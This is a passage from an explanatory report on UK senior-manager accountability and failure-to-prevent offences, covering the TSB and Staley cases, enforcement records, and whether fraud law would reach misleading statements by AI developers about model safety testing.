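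The FCA's published enforcement policy is to compare the manager with a competent person in the same role at the time, without hindsight. The FCA looks at the size and complexity of the business, what the manager knew or should have known, and how they responded to warnings. Managers can delegate work, but they have to choose suitable people, give them clear instructions and check on them. The FCA also considers whether a manager had good reason to rely on someone else's advice.

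The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) confirms that the regulator also considers how long a manager had been in the role and when they could have acted. A manager who has just inherited a faulty system is in a different position from one who has run it for three years.

For breaches of the conduct rules, the FCA's guidance also emphasises "personal culpability". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says culpability depends in particular on whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. A manager can therefore be culpable through carelessness alone.

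### Penalties

If a regulator proves misconduct and considers action appropriate, it can impose a fine of any amount it thinks suitable or publish a statement of what the person did. It can also suspend the manager's approval, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years. Under a separate power, the regulators can ban people from working in financial services. The regulator usually has six years to begin proceedings from when it first knew of the misconduct or had information from which it could reasonably have inferred it.

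A manager who disputes the regulator's decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal. Breaking the duty of responsibility or the conduct rules is not a crime, so it does not lead to a criminal record or prison.

### The burden of proof that Parliament reversed, then restored

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* as amended in 2013, the regulator would have had to prove only the first three elements of the duty of responsibility. The manager would then have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament later used a similar structure for failure to prevent fraud, where the organisation must prove that its procedures were reasonable.

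The government announced in October 2015 that it would abandon the reversed burden of proof. It was preparing to extend the SMCR from banks to all regulated financial firms, including thousands of small ones, and argued that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for so many businesses. The FCA's acting chief executive, Tracey McDermott, said that firms' focus on this element had risked distracting them from the rest of the reforms. Banks had campaigned against the reversed burden, and critics accused the government of giving in to them.

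The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* removed the requirement for managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps and instead required the regulator to prove they had not. The change took effect on 10 May 2016, the same day as the duty of responsibility, so no manager ever had to meet the original requirement.

Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, thought the change would make little difference to the substance of the regime. He was right about cases with good records. Regulators can compel firms to hand over documents and answer questions, so managers have less of an evidential advantage over them than companies usually have over prosecutors. But the burden of proof decides cases where the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. If nobody kept minutes of a crucial meeting, the manager would have lost under the 2013 version but may well win under the present one.

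A reversed burden of proof is also harder to justify for the duty of reasonable steps than for the offence of failure to prevent fraud, because a manager could have lost their career without the regulator having to prove that anyone had been dishonest.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, used computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. In April 2018 it moved its customers' records to a new platform over a single weekend. The data transferred successfully, but the platform did not work properly. Customers could not get into their accounts or make payments, the problems affected every branch, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 the FCA and PRA fined it a total of £48.65 million.

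Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and an approved senior manager. His responsibilities included the bank's outsourcing of the new platform to SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell. SABIS relied heavily on subcontractors.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. As the project developed, TSB had not adequately reassessed whether SABIS could do the work. Shortly before the move, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready, but partly on the basis of what it expected of its subcontractors. The PRA thought Abarca should have made sure that TSB questioned this confirmation more closely.

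The PRA could penalise Abarca for accepting a supplier's assurances without checking them well enough. It did not accuse him of lying or of knowing that the platform would fail, so its findings would not have supported a fraud case against him.

The PRA relied on the conduct rule about compliance with regulatory requirements, not on the duty of responsibility, though the two overlap so much that it could probably have used either. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. Settling also reduced his fine by 30 per cent from £116,600. The fine was tiny compared with the bank's.

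### Jes Staley and the letter to the FCA

The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, concerned a misleading statement. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Barclays replied in October that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein. It added that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in December 2015.

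Other people at Barclays drafted the letter, but Staley read and approved it. He had described Epstein in emails as one of his deepest and most cherished friends, and had been in touch with him in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

In 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior jobs in financial services. He challenged the decision, and the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. It agreed that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million, taking into account that Barclays had withheld his deferred shares.

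A person is reckless about misleading a regulator if they realise that a statement may mislead it and unreasonably take that risk. Because recklessness is a state of mind, the FCA had to prove more about Staley's thinking than the PRA did about Abarca's. The FCA relied on the rules requiring integrity and openness with regulators, and the case did not depend on whether Staley had taken reasonable steps to supervise others.

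The FCA still had less to prove than a fraud prosecutor, who would have had to show that Staley was dishonest and that he approved the letter to gain money or cause a loss. A chief executive who misleads a regulator only to avoid embarrassment has probably not committed fraud, but can still lose the right to run a bank. The FCA could bring the case only because Barclays was a regulated firm whose managers owed the FCA a duty of openness.

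### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The 2013 legislation also created a crime for the worst mismanagement. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act, a senior manager of a bank, building society or large investment firm can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes the institution to fail. The prosecutor must prove that the manager:

- took or agreed to the decision, or did not take available steps to prevent it
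- knew at the time that carrying it out might cause the institution to fail
- behaved in a way that fell far below what was reasonable for someone in that position

The decision must then actually have caused the failure.

This crime did not apply to Abarca or Staley, because both banks survived. It would also be hard to prove after a collapse. Banks usually fail after many decisions by many people, often during a wider crisis, and a prosecutor would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that one decision caused the failure. The manager could reply that almost any large loan or acquisition carries some risk of disaster. A regulator using the duty of responsibility avoids these difficulties because it needs to prove only a breach of the rules and that the manager did not take reasonable steps, and it can act before a bank collapses.

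### The April 2026 reforms

The government and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the SMCR. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), most of the first set of changes took effect on 24 April 2026. They deal mainly with paperwork and appointments. For example, firms can now report changes to statements of responsibilities every six months instead of reporting each one as it happens.

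When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm can appoint a stand-in for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. Previously, the regulators had to receive and decide any application within those 12 weeks. Now the firm only has to submit a complete application by then, and the stand-in can continue while the regulators consider it.

In return, the PRA applied the senior manager conduct rules to these stand-ins. Most of the eight respondents who commented supported this. One objected that it was unreasonable to judge an interim manager by the same standard as a permanent one, but the PRA thought its existing approach to time in the role already dealt with this. The duty of responsibility still covers only people with regulatory approval, so a regulator would have to use the conduct rules to act against a stand-in.

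The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the Treasury proposed to remove the annual certification requirement from legislation and let the regulators design a replacement. It also plans to let them allow firms to fill some senior management jobs by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. It would repeal the legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and for conduct rule training and reporting, and leave these matters to the regulators' rules.

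The Treasury did not propose to change what a regulator must prove under the duty of responsibility. Managers whose appointments firms only have to notify to the regulator would have the same obligations as managers the regulator approves. Parliament would have to amend sections 66A and 66B, because both currently define a senior manager as someone with regulatory approval.

The change to statements of responsibilities could weaken the duty indirectly. A regulator has to prove that a particular manager was responsible for the area where the breach occurred, and the statement is often the best evidence of this. Some respondents to the Treasury said the legal requirements help stop firms blurring responsibilities. The effect of the change will depend largely on whether the regulators keep similar requirements in their rulebooks.

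### Managers whose firms use AI

The SMCR has no special rules for AI. If an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims, the senior manager for claims is still responsible for them. The FCA and PRA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms don't need a separate senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects regulators to look first at a firm's chief operations officer, who usually runs its technology, and its chief risk officer. But it doubts that the head of claims could escape responsibility by blaming either of them.

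It is less clear what steps are reasonable when a manager can't fully understand or predict an AI system. The Treasury Committee heard evidence that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools. In January 2026 it concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

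To illustrate the difficulty, Addleshaw Goddard describes an AI tool that cuts the time taken to make decisions about customers from a month to two days. The manager approved it after a successful pilot and advice that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool reaches the same result as before in 95 per cent of cases, but fails badly in the other 5 per cent and seriously harms those customers. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the present rules leave the question open.

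The answer probably depends more on what the manager did after approving the tool than on the approval itself. A manager who sampled the tool's decisions every week and suspended it when the failures appeared would have a good case. The case would be weak if the manager knew that the tool could fail unpredictably but had no means of detecting failures, even if the pilot results were excellent. The answer would also depend on whether the manager could have identified the riskiest cases in advance and kept a person in charge of them.

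The FCA commissioned Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to review AI in retail financial services. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) found that the senior managers regime still applies and that none of the firms consulted wanted a different model of accountability. The firms wanted to know how to comply with the existing one as they automate more work. Mills described a range of human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who sets limits and monitors a system that acts continuously. He warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as people move towards the observer's role, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

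The law firm A&O Shearman expected clarification to follow, noting in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, more than two months before the Committee's deadline, and updated it on 1 December. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists its three main subjects as governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reported that the FCA had found weak oversight and unclear accountability in firms already using AI.

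The FCA has therefore published guidance, but lawyers disagree about how much it helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it does little to clarify what regulators expect. Examples of good practice can show a manager what other firms do, but not how much testing or monitoring is enough to avoid a penalty, which was the harder part of the Committee's request.

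On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page on AI systems that carry out tasks for people. The FCA reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with them and their senior managers when they use such systems, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The FCA also wants firms to set clear limits on what agents can do, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

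These obligations fall on the financial firm that uses an AI model, not usually on the company that developed it. If a developer tells a bank that its model passed a test, the bank's manager may have to justify relying on that claim. The developer's head of safety research has no equivalent duty unless the developer carries out regulated financial activities and that person is an approved senior manager there.

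### The three routes compared

| | Failure to prevent fraud | Senior manager's crime | Duty of responsibility in financial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose state of mind matters?** | The associated person who committed the base fraud | The senior manager who committed the crime, if the crime requires a guilty mind | Nobody's; the test is whether the manager's steps were reasonable |
| **Who bears the burden of proof?** | The prosecutor for the base fraud, beyond reasonable doubt; the organisation for its procedures, on the balance of probabilities | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | The regulator, on the balance of probabilities |
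| **What defence exists?** | Reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none | No procedures defence | No separate defence; the regulator must prove that the manager's steps fell short |
| **Who can be punished?** | The organisation; the fraudster separately, for the base fraud | The organisation and the manager | The manager; the firm separately, for its own breach |

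## What have these laws achieved so far?

The offence of failing to prevent bribery has led to a few convictions and some very large settlements. The tax evasion offence has led to one charge and no convictions. The fraud offence, which nobody has publicly used, and the senior manager rule are both too new to judge. Some evidence suggests that the older laws changed how companies behave, but most of it comes from the companies or people who work with them.

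### Convictions, settlements and penalties

The bribery offence took effect in July 2011. By October 2024 the SFO had brought three prosecutions under it, according to the Home Office. Sweett Group, the oil services firm Petrofac and the British arm of the commodities trader Glencore all pleaded guilty. Petrofac had to pay £77 million in 2021 and Glencore £281 million in 2022, although Glencore's total also covered offences of bribery itself, not just failing to prevent it. The Crown Prosecution Service won a fourth conviction, against Skansen. In April 2025 the SFO charged United Insurance Brokers over alleged bribes in Ecuador.

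Companies have settled more often than they have gone to court. The Home Office counted ten deferred prosecution agreements by October 2024. In the largest, Airbus agreed to pay about €991 million in the UK. The Ultra Electronics agreement brought the total to eleven in May 2026 and was the SFO's first since 2021, according to Gherson's *The SFO Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026). Convictions and settlements together have averaged about one company a year.

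The tax evasion offences have been used much less. By January 2024, more than six years after they took effect, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had not charged any company under them. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports that the MP Dame Margaret Hodge called the law a "paper tiger". HMRC first charged a company in August 2025: Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport. It alleges a fraud involving tax credits for research and development. It also charged six individuals, including a former director of the firm, with offences such as cheating the public revenue and money laundering.

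The defendants appeared at Manchester Crown Court on 7 August 2025 but did not enter formal pleas, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025). The court provisionally set the trial for 27 September 2027, almost exactly ten years after the offences took effect.

HMRC does not seem to have many more cases close to trial. At the end of 2025 it had 11 live investigations, the same number as a year earlier, and was reviewing another 32 possible cases. It had examined and rejected 126, according to ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026).

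No case involving the fraud offence had been publicised by its first anniversary in September 2026, as Miller noted, and none appears to have become public by early December. There may be undisclosed investigations. The Serious Fraud Office, responding to a freedom of information request about how many it had opened, would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

Miller finds the lack of cases unsurprising, because large fraud investigations take years. In November 2026 the SFO charged eight people over an alleged £251 million fraud at the investment firm London Capital & Finance, seven years after the firm collapsed (Prickett, 2026, *UK Serious Fraud Office charges eight people for $329M fraud*). Ultra settled eight years after first reporting itself. If a fraud committed in late 2025 took as long to resolve, the result would come in about 2033.

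Prosecutors may also use the fraud offence less than Parliament expected. Miller thinks it will often be easier to convict a company through a senior manager's crime, because prosecutors then don't have to prove an intention to benefit the company.

In financial services, the FCA and PRA penalised at least three approved senior managers under the SMCR's conduct rules between March 2016 and June 2025: Staley, Abarca and Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise. The regulators had already fined Staley a total of £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower at Barclays. The FCA fined Käärmann £350,000 in 2024 for not telling it about a penalty for his personal taxes. Only Abarca's case was about how a manager ran part of a business, and none of the penalties relied on the duty of responsibility.

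Low enforcement numbers are hard to interpret. The Home Office expects the fraud offence to work mainly by deterrence, so it does not predict a large rise in prosecutions. But there would also be few prosecutions if companies ignored the law and nobody caught them. The SMCR figures also leave out cases where a firm removes a manager or drops a candidate before the regulator takes formal action.

### When the company settles and the individuals are acquitted

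In several cases a company accepted responsibility for a crime, but the individuals accused of committing it later went free:

| Company | Settlement | Alleged conduct | Accused individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarclad, a supplier to the steel industry | £6.55 million, July 2016 | Bribes to win contracts abroad | A jury acquitted three in July 2019 |
| Tesco Stores | £129 million penalty, April 2017 | False accounting | A judge stopped the trial of two in late 2018; the SFO dropped the case against a third in January 2019 |
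| Güralp Systems, a maker of seismic instruments | £2.07 million, October 2019 | Payments to a South Korean official | A jury acquitted three in December 2019 |

These results are possible because a settlement tests the evidence much less than a trial does. The prosecutor and the company agree a statement of facts. A judge then decides whether the agreement is in the interests of justice and whether its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. No witnesses are cross-examined. Individuals described in the statement cannot dispute it because they are not parties to the agreement.

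A reasonable suspicion based on some admissible evidence can be enough, if the prosecutor also has good grounds to think that further investigation would produce the rest of the evidence needed for a trial.

The acquittals do not prove that no crime took place, since the jury may only have been unsure that these particular defendants were guilty. In the Güralp case, an American court had convicted the South Korean official of laundering money he had received from seismology companies, which is separate evidence that something improper had happened. A failure-to-prevent charge can also rest on bribery by someone other than the people on trial, such as an agent.

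In September 2014 Tesco announced that it had overstated its expected half-year profits by about £250 million, largely by counting income from suppliers too early. The figures were clearly wrong, but to convict the executives charged, the prosecutor had to prove that they knew it. The trial judge found the evidence of their knowledge too weak to put to a jury, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

Tesco Stores settled a charge of false accounting rather than failure to prevent it. The identification doctrine therefore applied, so someone senior enough to count as the company had to have been dishonest. According to the agreed statement of facts, three executives knew about the misstatement. The courts had already cleared all three when the statement was published in January 2019, but Tesco could not recover its penalty.

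Subsidiaries of two government contractors, Serco in 2019 and G4S in 2020, later reached settlements that were also about fraud. The SFO's cases against former executives of both companies collapsed before a jury could decide them.

Even a company that doubts a crime took place can have good reasons to settle, because it avoids a long trial and a conviction and can get a large discount on the penalty. The managers who negotiate the settlement are often new and have little reason to defend their predecessors. The accused individuals face prison, which gives them a strong reason to contest the evidence.

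Bribery usually leaves a trail of payments, but a fraud case often depends mainly on what somebody knew or believed when they made a statement. Settlements test that question least. If the first fraud cases end in settlements, as Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* predicts, they will show a good deal about which procedures prosecutors consider inadequate, but much less about what a prosecutor must prove to establish the base fraud.

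Settlements can also be hard to enforce. Güralp never paid the sum it had agreed to, according to Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Group Bulletin January 2026* (2026). When the SFO went to court over the breach in November 2024, Güralp argued that the agreement had expired on 22 October.

### Did the Bribery Act change behaviour?

The main official evidence that a failure-to-prevent offence works comes from the House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019. The committee wrote that the offence of failing to prevent bribery "is regarded as particularly effective" and reported that many witnesses considered the Act an example to other countries.

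The committee gathered written and oral evidence from people such as lawyers, prosecutors, business representatives and campaigners. These witnesses would have seen companies introduce new policies, so their evidence on that is reasonable. It is much weaker on whether companies paid fewer bribes, because bribery is secret and the committee did not measure it before and after the Act. Some witnesses also had an interest in the answer, since companies want to appear honest and many lawyers earn fees from advising on compliance.

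When the Home Office assessed the fraud offence, it looked for official reviews done after the bribery and tax evasion offences took effect, and concluded that none seemed to exist. It therefore relied on the Lords committee for evidence that the bribery offence had improved corporate culture.

### The expected costs and benefits of the fraud offence

The Home Office estimated that the fraud offence would cost businesses £874 million over ten years, with a range of £740 million to £1,007 million. For an organisation with more than 500 employees, it expected average costs of about £30,100 to set up procedures and £3,100 a year after that.

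Training makes up about 70 per cent of the total estimated cost. The Home Office assumed that companies without suitable training would put every employee through a one-hour online course, because they can't know in advance who will commit fraud. This may be wrong, since a company could focus on the staff who sell products or report results. If companies trained only a tenth of their staff, the estimated cost would fall to about £320 million.

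The Home Office recorded the financial benefit as zero because it could not estimate how much fraud the offence might prevent, not because it expected no benefit. It had no data on how often companies commit fraud or how much the victims lose. Without that data, it also could not calculate how many frauds the offence would have to prevent to cover its costs.

According to the Home Office, fraud against individuals in England and Wales cost at least £6.8 billion in 2019. Preventing just over 1 per cent of that each year would save more than the offence's average annual cost. But the total includes fraud by online scammers and other criminals who don't work for large organisations, and training at those organisations would not stop them.

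The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the government's impact assessments, gave its opinion on this part of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 in October 2024. It accepted the assessment as fit for purpose after sending back an earlier version, but rated both the rationale for the offence and the cost-benefit analysis "weak". It wanted evidence that making companies carry out risk assessments and training could reasonably be expected to reduce fraud.

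The Home Office has promised a full review of the offence, including a survey. The Committee asked how the review would measure an improvement in "anti-fraud culture" and suggested collecting evidence early to provide a baseline. Without one, the review may have to rely on companies' recollections of how they behaved before September 2025, and companies that have spent money on new procedures are unlikely to report no change.

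### The regulator's view of the SMCR

The PRA's evaluation of the SMCR, published in December 2020, drew on a survey of firms, interviews and the views of the PRA's own supervisors. About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

The firms' near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were answering the regulator that supervises them. A bank that admitted its managers behaved no better than before would have invited questions. The regime also applied to all banks from the same day, which left no comparison group. Other reforms after the financial crisis, such as higher capital requirements, were changing banks during the same period.

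A 2019 FCA review of banks found that firms had put effort into the regime but often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Staff can complete their annual training without being able to explain this.

The regulator's opinion has not changed much since. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026), the regime is widely thought to have made financial firms safer and sounder. Most firms that responded to the PRA's consultation wanted less administration but supported the regime's aims. Their support is some evidence that the regime works, because firms usually have no reason to defend a rule that costs them money and achieves nothing, but it does not show how much misconduct the regime has prevented.

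### Independent studies

A few academic studies rely less on companies' own accounts of their success. *Bribes and Firm Value* (Zeume, 2017) used the Bribery Act as a natural experiment, comparing British companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe that the Act affected less. After the Act, British companies expanded and increased their sales more slowly in countries with a reputation for corruption. The share prices of British companies exposed to those countries had also fallen in the run-up to the Act.

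These results suggest that the Act changed how companies behaved, since those that adopted new policies but kept the same habits would have had no reason to lose business. The results don't show exactly why companies lost business. Some may have stopped paying bribes, while others may have given up honest business in risky markets to avoid trouble. The study also measured the effect of the whole Act, including its tougher rules for individuals, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the failure-to-prevent offence.

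Healy and Serafeim (2016), in *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, examined whether companies' descriptions of their anti-corruption programmes are informative. They used Transparency International's ratings of what 480 large companies had published about their programmes, adjusted for factors such as industry and country. Companies with lower ratings than expected were more likely to face corruption allegations in the media later. Published policies therefore seem to contain some information, but the study can't show that they prevented corruption, because honest companies may be more willing to write them.

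An older American study, *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002), was more discouraging. It compared large companies' ethics programmes with official records of their workplace safety violations and found that codes of conduct and ethics training were not associated with fewer violations. Official records make this a stronger test than a survey, although companies with bad safety records may have adopted ethics programmes in response.

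None of these studies examined fraud, and none tested a particular control, such as having someone outside a department check its results. There is better evidence that a credible threat of punishment changes where and how companies do business than that any training course or policy makes staff more honest.

### Self-reporting and rewards for whistleblowers

A threat of punishment is credible only if the authorities find out about crimes. The two best-documented cases about prevention procedures, Skansen and Ultra, might never have happened if the companies had not reported themselves. The SFO has also struggled to win cases. Its London Mining prosecution collapsed in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026).

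The SFO has tried to make self-reporting more predictable. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), which it updated on 13 October 2026, lets a company's lawyers discuss a possible report with the SFO's director of legal services before they reveal which company they represent. Once a company reports, the SFO undertakes to:

- make contact within 48 business hours
- decide within six months whether to investigate
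- finish settlement negotiations within six months of the company accepting an invitation, wherever possible

The investigation itself has no fixed time limit. The SFO promises only to finish it "within a reasonably prompt time frame", which may not reassure companies, given that Ultra's case took eight years.

A company is more likely to report itself if it thinks somebody else will report it first. On 12 October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026), on letting the SFO pay people who report economic crime. They could qualify wherever they live and wherever the information came from, so an employee at a company's American headquarters could claim a reward for evidence of a crime in the UK. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027.

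The idea of rewarding whistleblowers comes from the United States, where the financial markets regulator pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. The British government has not decided who would be eligible or whether to cap the rewards. It is also considering making it a crime to submit false reports or harass whistleblowers under the scheme, according to Ward-Brennan's *'Moral hazard'* (2026).

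The SFO handled 335 qualifying whistleblower disclosures in 2025–26 and took action on 333 of them, according to Equiniti's *Beyond Enforcement* (2026). "Action" may mean little more than an initial assessment, so the figure does not show how many disclosures led to a case. Because the SFO already receives a steady supply of information, rewards for whistleblowers would help most if they attracted better evidence rather than more reports. The best evidence in a fraud case is often a private message or a remark in a meeting that shows what somebody knew, and an insider may be the only person who can supply it.

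Lawyers disagree about the plan to pay whistleblowers. *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) found that white-collar crime lawyers considered it a significant and "inevitable" step. Jo Mackie, a partner at the law firm Michelmores, told Ward-Brennan that it was "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question the motives of a whistleblower who stood to be paid. A defence barrister would raise the payment in front of a jury. This matters less if the whistleblower brings documents, because jurors can read an email without trusting the person who supplied it.

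Other lawyers fear that rewards would damage trust within companies. An employee who hopes to be paid might go straight to the SFO without telling the compliance department, which would lose the chance to stop the fraud early. The government could reduce this risk by also rewarding people who report internally first. Companies would then have a strong reason to act quickly on internal reports, since the employee could go to the SFO next.

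## Would the present law reach an AI developer's misleading safety statement?

The present law would most easily reach an AI developer if one of its employees knowingly gave a false test result to win a British customer. It would seldom cover a broken promise to a government, or a sincere but overconfident judgement that a model is safe. No UK court appears to have decided a fraud case about a safety statement, so these conclusions rest on the wording of the offences and on how lawyers apply them to similar claims.

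### Who relies on safety statements?

Fraud by false representation requires an intended gain or loss of money or other property, so it matters who the statement was for. Business customers are the simplest case, because they pay the developer for the model. Investors also hand over money. Members of the public may pay for a subscription, but many use a free version or none at all. A false statement meant only to calm public fears about AI is probably not fraud.

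The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, is a harder case. An employee who gives it false information merely to avoid an embarrassing finding probably hasn't committed fraud. In the Home Office's river example, the company lied to an official body to avoid financial penalties, but AISI can't fine developers. That changes if the employee wants a good AISI result to show customers, since the person deceived doesn't have to be the person who pays. The prosecutor would then need evidence that the employee was thinking about sales.

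A US developer will often have a UK connection. UK law can apply if someone in its London office writes the statement, or if the statement leads a British bank to pay for a model. It is less clear whether UK law applies to a report published on a Californian website. A British reader's loss may be enough for it to apply, but if only American customers relied on the report and nobody in the UK helped produce it, British prosecutors have no case.

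### Reported test results

A prosecutor can check a factual claim such as "The model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in our tests" against the test records. If the true figure was 71 per cent and the employee who wrote the sentence to win a contract knew this, the base fraud is about as easy to prove as it can be.

A correct figure can still mislead if, for example, the developer tested only requests in English and the model refuses far fewer in Welsh. CMS lists half-truths told to reassure a customer among the possible grounds for a civil fraud claim. In a criminal trial, the jury would also have to be sure that the writer realised what customers would assume, as in the invented case of the crashed test.

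The failure-to-prevent offence can miss false results from outside testers. The testing company in the Home Office's laboratory example could be liable for its manager's false results, but a company with 60 staff would normally be too small for the offence to apply. The developer that hired it would probably not be liable either, because a tester usually provides services to the developer rather than on its behalf. If nobody at the developer knew the results were false, prosecutors could still charge the person who falsified them and, if that person was a senior manager, the testing organisation under section 250.

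### Claims that a safeguard is in place

A claim such as "we block requests for help with biological weapons" is also a statement of fact, but it can later become false, for example if an engineer switches off a filter by mistake or a new version of the model bypasses it.

A gap in an AI developer's safeguards can go unnoticed for a long time. According to a cyber security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier. If a developer tells customers during such a gap that its filters are working, the statement is false, but it is not fraud if the person making it doesn't know about the gap or suspect one.

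Once an engineer discovers the gap, anyone who knows about it and repeats the claim to make a sale faces serious legal risk. The position is less clear if the claim stays on the website but nobody repeats it. English courts treat some statements as continuing until the other person acts on them, so a prosecutor could argue that the original author is still making the claim. That argument would help the prosecutor only if the author had learned of the gap, and the engineer who found it may never have made any statement to customers.

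### Promises and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google and other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. On 25 March 2025, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety evaluation report. That August, the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". The letter now lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories.

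The lawmakers' letter relied on promises to test models before deployment, to be transparent about the testing, and to disclose how outside bodies such as governments were involved. They complained that Google had later published only a minimal "model card" with no real detail about outside evaluations. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that the six-page card appeared three weeks after the release and that a longer report seems to have followed in late June. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments.

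Nobody alleged a crime, and the fraud offence would be a poor fit. To count as fraud, a promise has to be insincere when it is made, and a late report in 2025 is weak evidence of what anyone at Google intended in 2024. A prosecutor would need something like a message from the time of the summit showing that the company planned to sign the promise and then ignore it.

The wording of the commitments also left room for honest disagreement. Developers promised to involve independent evaluators "as appropriate", and Fortune (2025) noted that the transparency pledge had exceptions. The letter argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, even if the developer calls it "experimental". An employee who sincerely understood "deploying" more narrowly would not have been lying. The promises had no obvious link to money either, since Google made them to governments. A good reputation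 may eventually bring in customers, but the prosecutor must show that somebody intended the promise to bring a financial gain.

Google also told Nolan in its answer that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This was a claim about something that had already happened, not a promise, so a prosecutor could check it against AISI's records. Nothing in the dispute suggests that it was false. But a developer's employee who invented such a test to reassure a corporate customer could commit a base fraud, even though breaking the original promise was not one.

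### Overall judgements and METR's review of Anthropic

A statement that a model is safe enough to release is mainly an opinion. It can still be a false representation if the speaker doesn't hold that opinion, because it implies that they do. A head of safety who tells colleagues that a model is too dangerous to release, and then assures an investor that it is safe, has misrepresented her own state of mind. An expert's opinion may also imply that there is evidence for it.

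Experts often disagree about whether the evidence for a safety claim is good enough. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, argued that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in its discussion of the dangers of automating AI research, overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate that research before fully automating it. Such criticism can show that a conclusion is badly supported, but not that the developer didn't believe it.

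METR's criticism of the next risk report concerned a more precise claim. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

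In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

METR did not accuse Anthropic of a crime, and the known facts are evidence against fraud. The public wording matched the company's central estimate, but it left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. Anthropic also showed the fuller version to an outside evaluator, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to hide it.

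METR separately estimated that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was for a later date and measured improvement from all causes, not just AI assistance, so it can't prove the August statement was false.

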